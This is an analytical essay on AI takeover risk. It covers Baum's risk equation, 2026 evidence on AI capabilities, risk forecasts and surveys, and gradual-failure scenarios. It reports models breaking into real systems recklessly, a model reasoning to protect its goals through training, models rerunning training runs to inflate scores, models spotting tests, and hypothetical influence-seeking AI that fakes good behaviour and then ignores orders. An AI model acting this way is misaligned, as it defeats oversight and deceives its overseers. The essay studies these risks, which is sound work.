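$$R = P_T(C_1, \dots, C_6) \times P_K(C_7)$$

$R$ is the risk of a takeover catastrophe from a particular AI system or group of systems. $P_T$ is the probability that it could take over, and $P_K$ is the probability that a takeover catastrophe would follow if it could. For example, if $P_T$ were 2% and $P_K$ were 50%, $R$ would be 1%. Ten successive models, each with an independent risk of 1%, would have a combined risk of 9.6%, so a low risk from one model can still be worrying.

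$P_K$ is easy to get wrong because it applies only to systems that are able to take over. Baum considered the possibility that language models recognise patterns in text without understanding the world. Such a model might never try to seize resources, but it probably couldn't take over anyway. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a new model does understand the world. If it does, it has a 20% chance of being able to take over and, independently, a 50% chance of having dangerous goals. $P_T$ is then $0.1 \times 0.2$, or 2%, and $P_K$ is 50%, so the risk is again 1%. Using the overall chance of dangerous goals, $0.1 \times 0.5$ or 5%, as $P_K$ would give a risk of 0.1%, which is ten times too low.

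$P_T$ is harder still, because Baum did not specify how the six capabilities combine. Suppose a takeover requires all six, and a future model has a 50% chance of being good enough at each. If the six are independent, $P_T$ is $0.5^6$, or about 1.6%. If they all come from a single general ability, so a model has all or none of them, $P_T$ is 50%. Baum notes that one capability can also strengthen another. For example, an AI can trick someone into revealing a password or use its profits to buy computing power.

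### Why Baum judged the risk low

Baum concluded that the models of the time had a low, "perhaps very low", probability of being able to take over, mainly because they were poor at planning. He thought strategizing was arguably the most important capability for a takeover, and GPT-4 failed even at simple puzzles that required looking ahead. When asked for a sentence that would still make sense with its words in reverse order, as "Alice likes Bob" does, it gave "We need both to survive". He also saw large gaps in the models' abilities in self-improvement, hacking and research.

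He did not put the probability at zero because models might have undiscovered abilities, takeover might require less than he thought, and models might be hiding what they could do. He was less sure about future models. He suspected that deep learning, the technique behind language models, had fundamental limits, but he knew that experts disagreed and that new models kept surprising people.

Baum therefore recommended watching for warning signs, above all improvements in the six capabilities. He also listed certain milestones in deep learning and any attempt by an AI to acquire power. If such signs appeared, governments and companies might need stronger measures, such as halting development until the danger was resolved. Until then, he thought drastic measures might not be justified. Yudkowsky had proposed a worldwide moratorium, backed by airstrikes on data centres if necessary, and Baum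 pointed out that this could make nuclear war more likely.

### The seven characteristics in late 2026

Baum wrote in 2024 that he would be much more concerned if language models were doing most of the cutting-edge research on language models (C1). AI companies are now much closer to that point. METR, an independent non-profit that evaluates AI, studied Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, for eleven weeks and published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models had been rising about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR ruled out faster growth in computing power as the cause and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI. If that means 80% of the extra speed,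 Anthropic would be progressing only about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI help.

These figures are quite uncertain. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and that it falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Most of the tasks have clear answers, unlike much real research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders must rely heavily on METR's judgement.

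People still direct the research. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI of whether AI could do a whole project alone. Two leading models each had 3,000 hours on specialised chips to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published and that the models had never seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain after an adjustment for running time, and Claude Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. So AI can't yet replace a research team, though it can greatly speed up one whose members choose the problems and check the answers. Some evidence suggests that AI is also getting better at choosing. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) cites a comparison of decisions about AI research in which Anthropic's Mythos Preview model beat human researchers 64% of the time, up from 50%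 for Claude models released in 2025.

Faster research doesn't necessarily lead to the intelligence explosion that Good described. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the futurist Ramez Naam estimates that the feedback from AI to better AI would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. His estimate is a good reason to doubt that a rapid takeover by a single system is close, but Baum's gradual class of takeover doesn't require an intelligence explosion.

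The finding on planning (C2) is the most outdated. METR estimates the length of the programming tasks an AI can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that this length rose from 4 minutes for GPT-4 (released March 2023) to about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (released February 2026). The figure for Opus 4.6 could be anywhere from 5 to 66 hours, but even 5 hours is 75 times as long as 4 minutes.

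These tasks are tidier than real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that the tasks AI can handle in practice are far shorter, and that the gap between benchmarks and reality is growing. Long programming tasks also don't usually include an opponent who is trying to stop the AI, whereas Baum's definition of strategizing does. Leading models no longer perform poorly on basic planning, but it is much less clear whether they could outmanoeuvre determined humans over months or years.

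Baum's evidence on persuasion (C3) was mostly anecdotes and games. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg and colleagues, June 2026) reported that AI out-persuaded debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. However, persuading a stranger to donate is much easier than persuading a security team to ignore an attack.

Baum's finding on hacking (C4) no longer holds. He thought models would need additional capabilities before they could carry out cyber operations by themselves. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of several incidents in which its models had broken into real outside systems during security tests. Anthropic judged that the models had pursued their tasks recklessly and discounted evidence that the systems were real, but it found no attempt to conceal their actions. The incidents are evidence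 that models can hack independently, but not that they planned to take over, since they were carrying out tasks people had given them.

On research (C5), Baum described models as tools for human scientists and said the best ones were custom-built. General-purpose models have since made major discoveries in mathematics. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published in November 2026, recounts how one of the company's models began resolving one open problem after another. Mathematics is unusually well suited to AI because a proof is either right or wrong and needs no laboratory. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* finds that agents make progress on tasks where success is easy to verify, but can't yet do open-ended research. A new surveillance system or weapon would also require factories, materials and trials, so progress in mathematics is only partial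 evidence that AI could develop one by itself.

The economic evidence (C6) is also mixed. METR found that Anthropic employees with access to the company's best internal model considered themselves about twelve times as productive, which is hard to reconcile with research going only about twice as fast. Some of the difference may be exaggeration, and some may be work that AI doesn't speed up. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a more direct comparison, in which six models tried to speed up the training of a small language model. People had spent roughly $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. The best AI achieved more than people for the same money only on budgets up to about $3,300. AI can clearly do valuable work, as C6 requires, but the economy is a long way from no longer needing people.

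Whether models have dangerous goals (C7) is still the hardest question, but one of Baum's more reassuring suggestions, that models might have no notion of escaping their limitations, has become much less plausible. The safety lab Apollo Research reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 occasionally reasons, without any prompting, about how its actions during training will shape future models. It seemed to be protecting goals that it believed its developers wanted, but Apollo warned that the same reasoning could preserve bad goals. In Epoch AI's test, both models repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and their records show that they recognised this would inflate their results. Although neither case involves a desire to rule the world, the first shows a model taking account of its own training, and the second shows models pursuing a score in ways their users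 would not want.

Baum's worry that models might hide their abilities also matters more now. In November 2026, METR researchers reported that recent models are getting better at distinguishing tests of their alignment from tests of their capabilities, often because the setting looks fake. A model that recognises a test may behave well in it but differently elsewhere, so good results are weaker evidence about $P_K$ than they were in 2024.

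### What the new evidence does to the estimate

$P_T$ must be higher than it was in 2024, since Baum's low estimate depended mainly on poor planning. How much higher depends partly on whether the six capabilities rise together. OpenAI's post gives some reason to think they do, because it describes predicting text as the basis of a model's intelligence and says that new abilities in mathematics and hacking emerged as prediction improved. That resembles the case in which one general ability brings all six, where $P_T$ is 50% instead of 1.6%. But Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that how well models predict text barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that time came from later stages of training, so better prediction can't be the only source of new abilities.

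$P_T$ can rise and still be low. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models of July 2026 were low, but METR also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* explains that this threshold is the point where AI speeds up Anthropic's research enough to make two years of progress in one. By then, Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring all of its internal AI development.

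Several of the warning signs on Baum's list have therefore appeared, most clearly in self-improvement, planning and hacking. By his reasoning, the case for stronger measures is now much better than it was in 2024. Some AI companies have reached a similar view. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a voluntary worldwide slowdown in September 2026. OpenAI and Google DeepMind supported him, but President Trump and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia did not. OpenAI has proposed that developers agree not to exceed a set level of prediction accuracy until they can better understand and monitor their models, which is close to the conditional halt Baum had in mind.

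### Bad futures that the equation leaves out

Baum's equation applies only to takeovers that succeed. A failed AI takeover that killed hundreds of millions of people would add nothing to $R$, although it would easily meet Sotala's definition of a catastrophic risk.

The comfortable future is harder to classify. It involves a takeover, so it counts towards $R$ if the result is catastrophic. Baum defines a catastrophe as a large decline in the world's moral value, and gives examples such as mass death, worse living conditions and great suffering. None of these happens in the comfortable future, so the right figure for $P_K$ depends partly on how much one values self-government.

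The equation omits permanent rule by people who use AI. In another of Sotala's scenarios, Google follows an AI strategist's advice and becomes too powerful for anyone to stop. It ends up as the dominant world power after the AI secretly sabotages everyone else's AI projects. Sotala treats this as a case in which the AI is really in control. If the AI instead faithfully did what a few executives wanted, and they intended to rule forever, it would need much the same capabilities, C1 to C6, and the outcome could be just as permanent and just as bad. But $R$ would be zero, because no AI would have taken over.

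Making AI more obedient could even increase this risk. Suppose that $P_T$ is 20% and $P_K$ is 10%, so the risk from an AI takeover is 2%, and there is also a 5% chance that a small group uses AI to seize power permanently. The total is 7% if the two can't both happen. Now suppose that engineers make the AI perfectly obedient. The 2% disappears, but would-be dictators no longer need to fear that the AI will turn on them, and the chance that some group succeeds might rise to 10%. The total risk would then have gone up, while the equation would record a complete success. (These numbers are invented, and obedience might not help dictators this much, especially if many rival groups had equally good AI.)

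People could also use AI to cause more familiar catastrophes. The Center on Long-Term Risk's overview of how people might misuse transformative AI includes wars with weapons more destructive than nuclear ones and automated systems that undermine nuclear deterrence. The Center warns that different dangers can require opposite remedies. Closer surveillance might stop a terrorist from using AI to build a weapon, but a government could gradually extend that surveillance to its opponents, and a regime that could watch everyone would be much harder to remove.

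## How likely each outcome is: forecasts and the case for continuity, 2022 to 2026

Baum judged that existing language models were unlikely to take over, but gave no probability. Other researchers have asked groups of people for probabilities, and the typical answers range from about 0.1% to 50%. Some of that spread reflects disagreement about AI, and the rest comes from differences in who answered and what the question covered, since many surveys mix catastrophe with transformation.

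### The tournament of 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. About half of its 169 participants were experts in subjects such as AI, nuclear weapons and biology. The others were "superforecasters", people with an outstanding record of predicting events months or a few years ahead.

Clancy (2024) explains in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* that participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them with others of their own type, then joined mixed groups, and finally read the other groups' arguments. They could revise their forecasts throughout. Forecasts about 2100 can't be checked in time to reward participants, so the organisers offered prizes for accuracy on questions about 2024 and 2030, and in some cases rewarded people for predicting what other participants would say.

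The table gives median forecasts for 2100. A catastrophe meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction meant that fewer than 5,000 people remained. The figures for all causes come from *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. The experts in the last two rows are all AI experts.

| Outcome by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
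| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Catastrophe from AI | 12% | 2.13% |
| Extinction from AI | 3% | 0.38% |

The AI experts' median forecast for extinction is 25% of their median for catastrophe, compared with 18% for superforecasters. Dividing one median by another is only a rough guide, but it suggests that the two groups disagree mostly about how likely an AI catastrophe is, and much less about how likely one would be to kill everyone.

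By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's shorter-term questions had answers. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* finds that experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall. Both groups underestimated AI progress, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* adds that superforecasters underestimated it more. That is some reason to trust their low estimates of AI risk less, though not a very strong one, because someone can be wrong about how well AI will do on a mathematics test and still be right about whether it will cause human extinction.

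### What the survey questions combine

In October 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and their colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published work on AI. In one version of a question, they asked for the probability that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 1,321 people answered this version, with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The mean is higher because some respondents gave very large probabilities.

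The survey result can't distinguish a researcher who gives extinction a 4.9% chance and permanent disempowerment 0.1% from one who gives the reverse, because both would answer 5%. The first is worried almost entirely about the deadly future, and the second about something more like the comfortable one.

Another version of the question asked about outcomes *as bad as* extinction. Between 38% and 51% of respondents gave such outcomes at least a 10% chance, depending on the wording. This version requires a value judgement. Someone who expects humans to lose all influence over civilisation, but doesn't mind much, should give disempowerment a high probability and outcomes as bad as extinction a low one.

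Wording also affects forecasts of transformation. Respondents to the same survey gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047, but a 50% chance that every occupation would be fully automated only by 2116. An occupation is roughly a set of tasks, so the 69-year gap is hard to justify.

*Views on AI Existential Risk* reports a survey in which Harvard researchers asked the audience of a public event about AI risk an adapted version of the combined question. Before the event, the median answer was between 40% and 60%. The difference from 5% can't be attributed to any one cause, because the audience had chosen to attend, the survey offered ranges instead of a blank to fill in, the researchers had added the word "unimpeded" to the question, and more than two years of AI progress had passed.

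Forecasts also define "catastrophe" differently. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports that 272 experts gave at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years to 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk. *Prioritizing Risks from AI* defines a catastrophic outcome as one that kills more than a million people, costs more than $100 billion, or has equally serious intangible effects. A single severe hurricane can cost $100 billion. The tournament's threshold was much higher, at 10% of humanity, or about 800 million deaths today, so the two sets of forecasts are not directly comparable.

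### A century or a thousand years

The tournament had left experts and superforecasters far apart, so in April and May 2023 the Institute brought together 22 people, eleven concerned about AI and eleven sceptical, to find out why. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes the project. The concerned participants were experts recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by others in the effective altruism movement. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. Over eight weeks of reading, writing and video calls, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

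The two groups' forecasts hardly moved. The concerned group's median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding was probably not the main reason they disagreed.

The groups looked much more alike when they considered a longer period and a wider range of bad outcomes:

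| Question | Concerned median | Sceptical median |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | 20% | 0.12% |
| More than 60% of people die within five years, before 2100 | 32% | 1% |
| At least one of several very bad outcomes from AI within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% |
| AI outperforms humans in over 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100 | 88% | 90% |
| Year in which AI has displaced humans as the main force shaping the future | 2045 | 2450 |

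On the first question, the concerned group's figure is about 170 times the sceptics' figure. On the thousand-year question, it is only a third higher. Some of this closer agreement must come from the longer period and some from the broader outcomes, since the thousand-year question also counts a 50% fall in population or average well-being below 4 out of 10, both of which are milder than an existential catastrophe.

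The sceptics' 30% is probably higher than their 0.12% both because it covers a thousand years and because it includes outcomes short of existential catastrophe. As a rough calculation, spreading the 30% evenly over the thousand years would put about 2.3 percentage points before 2100, which is about nineteen times the 0.12%. So either the sceptics expect most of the danger to come later, or they are thinking mainly of the lesser outcomes. Rosenberg and colleagues report that the sceptics spread their probability more evenly over time, while the concerned group put most of theirs before 2100.

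The last row of the table, the most interesting for the transformation framing, shows when, if ever, participants expected AI to dominate humans at least as thoroughly as humans dominated other species in 2023. The typical sceptic expected this to happen, but 405 years later than the typical concerned participant did. A sceptic about catastrophe this century can therefore still expect humans to lose their dominant position eventually. This needn't be a bad outcome, and some participants didn't consider it one.

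The study's main question leaves that possibility out. It defined an existential catastrophe as extinction or an "unrecoverable collapse", in which, for at least a million years, either world output stays below $1 trillion a year or the population stays below one million. World output is now over $100 trillion. A permanent AI takeover of a rich, crowded world would meet none of these conditions, so neither the 20% nor the 0.12% forecast includes the comfortable future. Even the thousand-year question would not count it if people rated their lives at 4 or above.

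### Why the two groups stayed apart

Participants also looked for "cruxes", questions whose answers by 2030 would change their minds. A typical example for a concerned participant who starts at 25% might be an event with a 20% chance of happening. If it happens, the participant's estimate falls to 6.2%, and if it doesn't, the estimate rises to 29.7%. The average of the two, weighted by how likely they are, has to equal the starting point:

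$$0.2 \times 6.2\% + 0.8 \times 29.7\% = 25\%$$

One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down without human help. Such a finding would raise the median sceptic's estimate from 0.1% to 1%, but the sceptics thought there was only a 1% chance of it happening. On average, learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair of participants from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. The break-ins described in the previous section are relevant evidence, but hacking into a system falls well short of demonstrating all three abilities.

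Other possible discoveries would change only one group's estimate. Both groups gave a 5% chance that a widely accepted theoretical solution to AI alignment would be found by 2030. Such a solution would cut the concerned group's estimate from 25% to 2% and leave the sceptics' unchanged. The most informative question for each group was whether people it already trusted would change their minds.

The deeper disagreement was about starting assumptions. Sceptics reasoned from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and distrusted arguments with many theoretical steps. The concerned participants started with the extinction of many large mammals on most continents when humans arrived. Whether AI is more like a new machine or a new species cannot be settled by a forecasting question about 2030.

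*Why They Disagree* reaches a similar conclusion from podcast interviews. It uses several language models to break each speaker's argument into premises and find those that conflict. Among the guests who discussed existential risk, the conflicts were mainly about forecasts and about what causes what. The AI researchers Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, for example, both consider human extinction unacceptable but disagree about how quickly AI will improve and whether people could recover from its failures. Evidence could help resolve such disagreements, though the 22 forecasters' example suggests it may do so slowly.

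### The expert panels of 2025 and 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public about once a month. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) covers the May and June 2026 round, in which the panel considered two scenarios for AI progress by 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant, while in the rapid one it can match or surpass the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks. The median expert gave a 2% chance with slow progress, and a 10% chance with rapid progress, that AI would kill more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period by 2100. With rapid progress, the median expert put the chance of a catastrophe on that scale from any cause at 15%.

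The same panel considered a bad transformation that need not kill anyone. The median expert gave roughly a 25% chance that, if AI progress is rapid, two of the eight democracies among the world's ten largest economies would become authoritarian by 2040. This is more likely than the catastrophe and would happen much sooner, though an authoritarian government is not necessarily permanent.

Combining the two scenario forecasts into one overall probability requires knowing how likely rapid progress is. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* originally presented one of the panel's scenario figures as a probability, although the question had asked panellists to predict other people's judgements. The Institute later corrected the error.

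The panel forecast transformation on a scale of technological importance devised by the forecaster Nate Silver, which puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at level 8, agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that experts gave AI a 35% chance of reaching level 8 by 2040, 24% for level 9 and 11% for level 10. So they thought AI was about as likely to match or exceed agriculture as to match only electricity. Superforecasters gave very similar answers. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, the average expected level rose by 0.20 among experts and by 0.39 among superforecasters, who had started lower.

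These figures don't show whether the change will be good. Nearly 58% of experts expected AI to have a positive overall effect on the United States over the next 20 years, so apparently many of them expect a large transformation and welcome it.

### The yearly chance of leaving the present

Clancy needed a number that covers both framings. He was trying to work out whether faster science does more good than harm, and past trends in income and health can answer that only while they continue. He calls the period in which they remain a useful guide the current "epistemic regime". It could end with explosive economic growth driven by AI, extinction or disempowerment by AI, nuclear war, or a world too different for anyone to forecast the effects of today's policies.

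If the chance of staying in the regime is $p$ each year, the chance of still being there after $t$ years is $p^t$. Clancy first estimated $p$ from the 2022 tournament, using forecasts of human extinction, of major catastrophes that did not involve biology, and of at least one year in which the world economy grows by more than 15%. These forecasts imply that the chance of leaving the regime is between 0.05% and 0.7% a year. Over the 77 years from 2023 to 2100, the chance of leaving is about 4% at the lowest rate and 42% at the highest. A middle value of 0.2% a year gives even odds that the world will still look broadly like the present in 350 years.

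Clancy thought this range was probably too low, since there may be other ways out of the regime and since the tournament didn't ask about anything after 2100. His own figure adds three parts together:

- 1.6% a year for transformative AI. An Open Philanthropy panel had given estimates between about 10% and 45% for AGI by 2043, and 1.6% a year corresponds to the midpoint, 27.5%.
- 0.08% a year for extinction from causes other than AI, which he derived from Ord's estimates.
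- 0.3% a year for a major economic break, because the growth of productivity has had about one such break since 1700.

The total is about 2% a year. At that rate, the present regime has an even chance of ending within 35 years and about a 22% chance of lasting until 2100. Baum and colleagues' argument that the status quo won't last then applies within a lifetime, not only over geological time.

Clancy chose 2% partly as a cautious assumption, though. It gives less weight to the distant benefits of science and so makes the case for pausing science stronger. It also assumes that the yearly chance never changes, whereas the concerned forecasters in 2023 expected most of the danger within a few decades. More recent forecasts give a similar rate for AI. The Institute's 2026 panel gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, with a median date of 2050 if that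 happens. This amounts to roughly a 40% chance by 2050, or 2.1% a year. (The panel's definition allows AGI to cost up to five times as much as a human worker, so it could exist for some time before it changed the economy much.)

AI accounts for four fifths of the 2%, and the calculation doesn't divide that share between wonderful and terrible outcomes. Clancy didn't need to divide it because his basic model assumes that science policy would not affect what happens after the regime ends, but existential risk depends on what happens then.

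### Four ways to survive

*AI Survival Stories*, by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, starts from the ways humanity might survive advanced AI, whereas most estimates of the chance that AI destroys humanity start from how it would happen. They argue that there are four main survival stories, and that humanity survives if any of them comes true. The probabilities in this table are invented, and each is the chance that a story comes true if all the stories above it have failed.

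| Survival story | What happens | Main difficulty | Invented chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | The science is too hard, so AI never becomes extremely powerful | Progress has been fast, and AI may help to improve AI | 20% |
| Cultural plateau | Humanity bans research that would make AI extremely powerful | Everyone has to agree, although each country and company gains by continuing | 10% |
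| Alignment | Powerful AI has goals that prevent it from destroying humanity | AI and people may compete for resources, and people plan to control AI | 60% |
| Oversight | People reliably detect and disable AI that wants to destroy humanity | The more powerful AI becomes, the more reliable the safeguards must be | 40% |

The probability of doom is the chance that all four fail. With $s_1$ to $s_4$ for the four chances of success,

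$$P(\text{doom}) = (1-s_1)(1-s_2)(1-s_3)(1-s_4)$$

and with the invented numbers this is $0.8 \times 0.9 \times 0.4 \times 0.6$, or about 17%.

A forecaster has to estimate each story's chance of success assuming that the earlier stories have failed, because the failures may be connected. They might give oversight a 40% chance of working in general but only 10% against an AI that people have already failed to align, since such an AI might be good at hiding its goals. Using 10% instead of 40% would raise the chance that every story fails from 17% to 26%.

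Cappelen and colleagues conclude that denying a significant risk requires unreasonable confidence in the four survival stories. If all four are equally likely to succeed, each needs about a 68% chance to bring the probability of doom down to 1%, and about 82% to bring it down to 0.1%. Giving 82% to all four, including a ban that has to last for thousands of years, does seem hard to justify. But the chances don't have to be equal, and someone who is 99% sure that alignment will succeed can give the other three stories no chance and still arrive at 1%.

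They consider the next few thousand years, so an optimist who doubts that powerful AI will be built has to argue that it will stay out of reach for millennia. If language models are about to run out of training data, that might delay powerful AI by decades, which would not be long enough.

The formula also treats destruction as certain if all four stories fail, which is open to doubt. It omits the possibility that the world is hard to destroy, for example because many rival AI systems hold one another back or institutions never hand over much power. If the world had a 50% chance of surviving for such reasons after all four stories had failed, the invented total would fall from 17% to under 9%.

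"Doom" here includes extinction, a drastic fall in population lasting thousands of years, and a loss of autonomy so complete that people can't make meaningful choices. It excludes a world where AI holds political power but leaves people a good deal of freedom in their private lives. The comfortable future would therefore count as survival, although many AI researchers in the 2023 survey would presumably have called it permanent and severe disempowerment.

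### AI at the pace of institutions

Some researchers accept that AI will be very important but doubt that it will bring either a sudden catastrophe or a sudden transformation. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity. They distinguish between inventing better AI methods, developing useful products, and the adoption of those products by people and organisations. Invention can be quick while adoption takes decades. Factories gained little from electric motors until their owners redesigned the buildings and reorganised the work. Hospitals and other places where mistakes can kill have good reasons to be slower still. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect the effects of AI to arrive gradually, and they recommend making society more resilient to the harm it may do.

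Many economists also expect gradual change. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked economists, AI company staff, policy researchers, superforecasters and the public about the US economy. The median forecast in every group was growth of 2.5% a year, only slightly above official projections. Even in a scenario where AI surpasses humans at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030, experts expected growth of around 4%. At that rate the economy would double in about 18 years instead of 28, a big change but one with precedents after the Second World War. Forecasters disagreed mostly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and much less about how soon it would arrive. In 2023, sceptical and concerned forecasters had also disagreed about AI's consequences despite agreeing about its capabilities.

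In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert forecast 5% growth in advanced economies in 2050 if AI progress is rapid, with a one-in-ten chance of at least 10%. The experts expected people's average rating of their own lives, now 5.44 out of 10, to barely change.

Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, tries to combine continuity with the other two views. AI resembles nuclear technology in its risk of irreversible disaster, the Industrial Revolution in its effects on work, and earlier computing in the way it spreads. He proposes five tests of whether the familiar pattern is breaking down:

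| Test | Sign of continuity | Sign of a break |
|---|---|---|
| Forecastability | Simple scaling models keep predicting AI's performance | They fail abruptly in many areas |
| Self-improvement | People oversee improvements to AI | AI substantially improves itself without oversight |
| Governance | Audits and incident reports reliably reduce harm | Harm grows faster than oversight |
| Resources | Computing power, energy and data still limit AI | These limits disappear |
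| Absorption | Jobs, schools and laws adapt within years | Change overwhelms them within months |

The evidence from 2026 doesn't clearly meet the standard for a break on any of these, but it isn't entirely reassuring. In spring 2026 the Institute's panel predicted that by the end of the year AI would complete software tasks of three to four hours with 80% reliability. METR already measured just over three hours on 8 May, while the survey was still open. AI also speeds up AI research considerably, as the previous section described, though people still direct the research. On governance, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models in June 2026. This shows that a government can act quickly, but the models were already public.

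Makrehchi sets no thresholds, so two people could apply his tests to the same facts and disagree. The tests may also give little warning, because a self-improving AI could move from the middle column to the last one faster than anyone could respond.

His argument from history has a more basic weakness. He lists seven upheavals, including the Black Death, the Industrial Revolution and nuclear weapons, and concludes that society eventually absorbed them all. Another on his list is the exchange of people, crops and diseases that followed Columbus's voyages. European states did absorb it, but many of the peoples of the Americas lost most of their population and control of their land. For them, it was both a catastrophe and a permanent change of course, caused by newcomers with more powerful technology. And people can't look back on their own extinction, so its absence from the historical record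 is weak evidence that it can't happen.

### The reply from those who expect a break

People who expect AI to break with the pattern of earlier technologies can accept everything Narayanan and Kapoor say about electricity. They can argue that AI is different because it might be able to redesign a factory, which electric motors could not do. If slow human adoption is what holds a technology back, AI that can plan the changes, write the software and run a new company could reduce that delay. Existing firms might take decades to reorganise, but they might also lose to new firms with hardly any staff.

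Economic theory gives this reply some support. Karger and colleagues cite a review by Trammell and Korinek of models in which AI automates both production and research. More output then allows more investment in AI, which produces more ideas and still more output, so growth can keep accelerating. They also cite Erdil and Besiroglu, who give roughly even odds of explosive growth by 2100 if AI can broadly replace human labour.

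A simple example shows why such models differ so much from the economists' forecast of 4%. Suppose that making anything takes ten equally long tasks. If AI makes nine of them instant but people still have to do the tenth, output can rise at most tenfold. Over fifty years, that is 4.7% growth a year, close to the economists' forecast. If AI can do the tenth task as well, this limit disappears. The two sides could therefore agree that AI will do the first nine tasks, disagree only about the tenth, and expect very different economies.

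The last tasks may be the hardest to automate, and some will stay with humans because people want a human judge, nurse or politician. Laws can also keep people in charge of tasks that AI could do. These are good reasons to expect slower change, and I don't think the economists' forecasts are unreasonable.

But forecasters have already had to raise their expectations of AI several times, and economists have never observed an economy in which every task was automated.

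## Sudden catastrophe or gradual loss of human control, 2019 to 2026

If AI eventually did every task, people could lose control of the world without any machine rebelling. Companies would still make money, parliaments would still pass laws and shareholders would still own their shares, but most people's wishes would no longer have much effect. Since 2019 several writers have tried to explain how this could happen, or how small harms from AI could add up to a collapse. These accounts end very differently, though readers often group them as "gradual".

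### Christiano's whimper and bang

In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI researcher Paul Christiano described two ways things could go wrong if people fail to build AI that tries to do what they want. He thought failure would probably not look like a powerful, malicious AI taking its makers by surprise.

In the "whimper", AI gets better at achieving whatever people can measure. A political campaign can test thousands of messages and keep the ones that persuade Bob to vote for Alice. No such test shows whether electing Alice would help create the society Bob wants. Because machine learning can try far more strategies than people can, it widens the gap between progress on goals that are easy to measure and progress on those that aren't. An automated police force might reduce reported crime by suppressing complaints. Investors might own shares in ever more profitable companies while advisers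 manipulate them into thinking their money is changing the world.

For a while, people notice such problems and choose better measures. Eventually the system becomes too complex for people to correct, so they hand correction to AI as well, and that AI also pursues something measurable. People get richer for a time, and there may never be a moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong. In the end, human values are only one influence on the future, and a fairly weak one.

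In Christiano's "bang" scenario, the danger begins in training, which keeps whatever behaviour scores well. A system that sought influence would score well because doing so would help it gain influence. Testing whether systems seem nice would favour those best at seeming nice. Christiano didn't know how often training would produce influence-seeking systems. Since training changes a system in small steps, it might instil the right behaviour before the system was capable enough to fake it.

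In Christiano's scenario, influence-seeking systems would behave well as long as doing so benefited them. Their incentives would change once society depended so heavily on automation that it could not recover if many systems failed together. A war, natural disaster or cyberattack might then set off a few failures that spread to other systems. Afterwards, people would face powerful systems they could not get rid of. Christiano also describes a version without destruction, in which military leaders give an order and their automated forces ignore it.

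Christiano's whimper and bang both begin with years of growing dependence on AI. The bang is both gradual and sudden, since it might happen within days after decades of preparation. Bostrom used "bang" in 2002 to mean the end of intelligent life, whereas Christiano's bang could leave billions of people alive.

### Small harms and a final shock

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, developed a similar contrast into two hypotheses:

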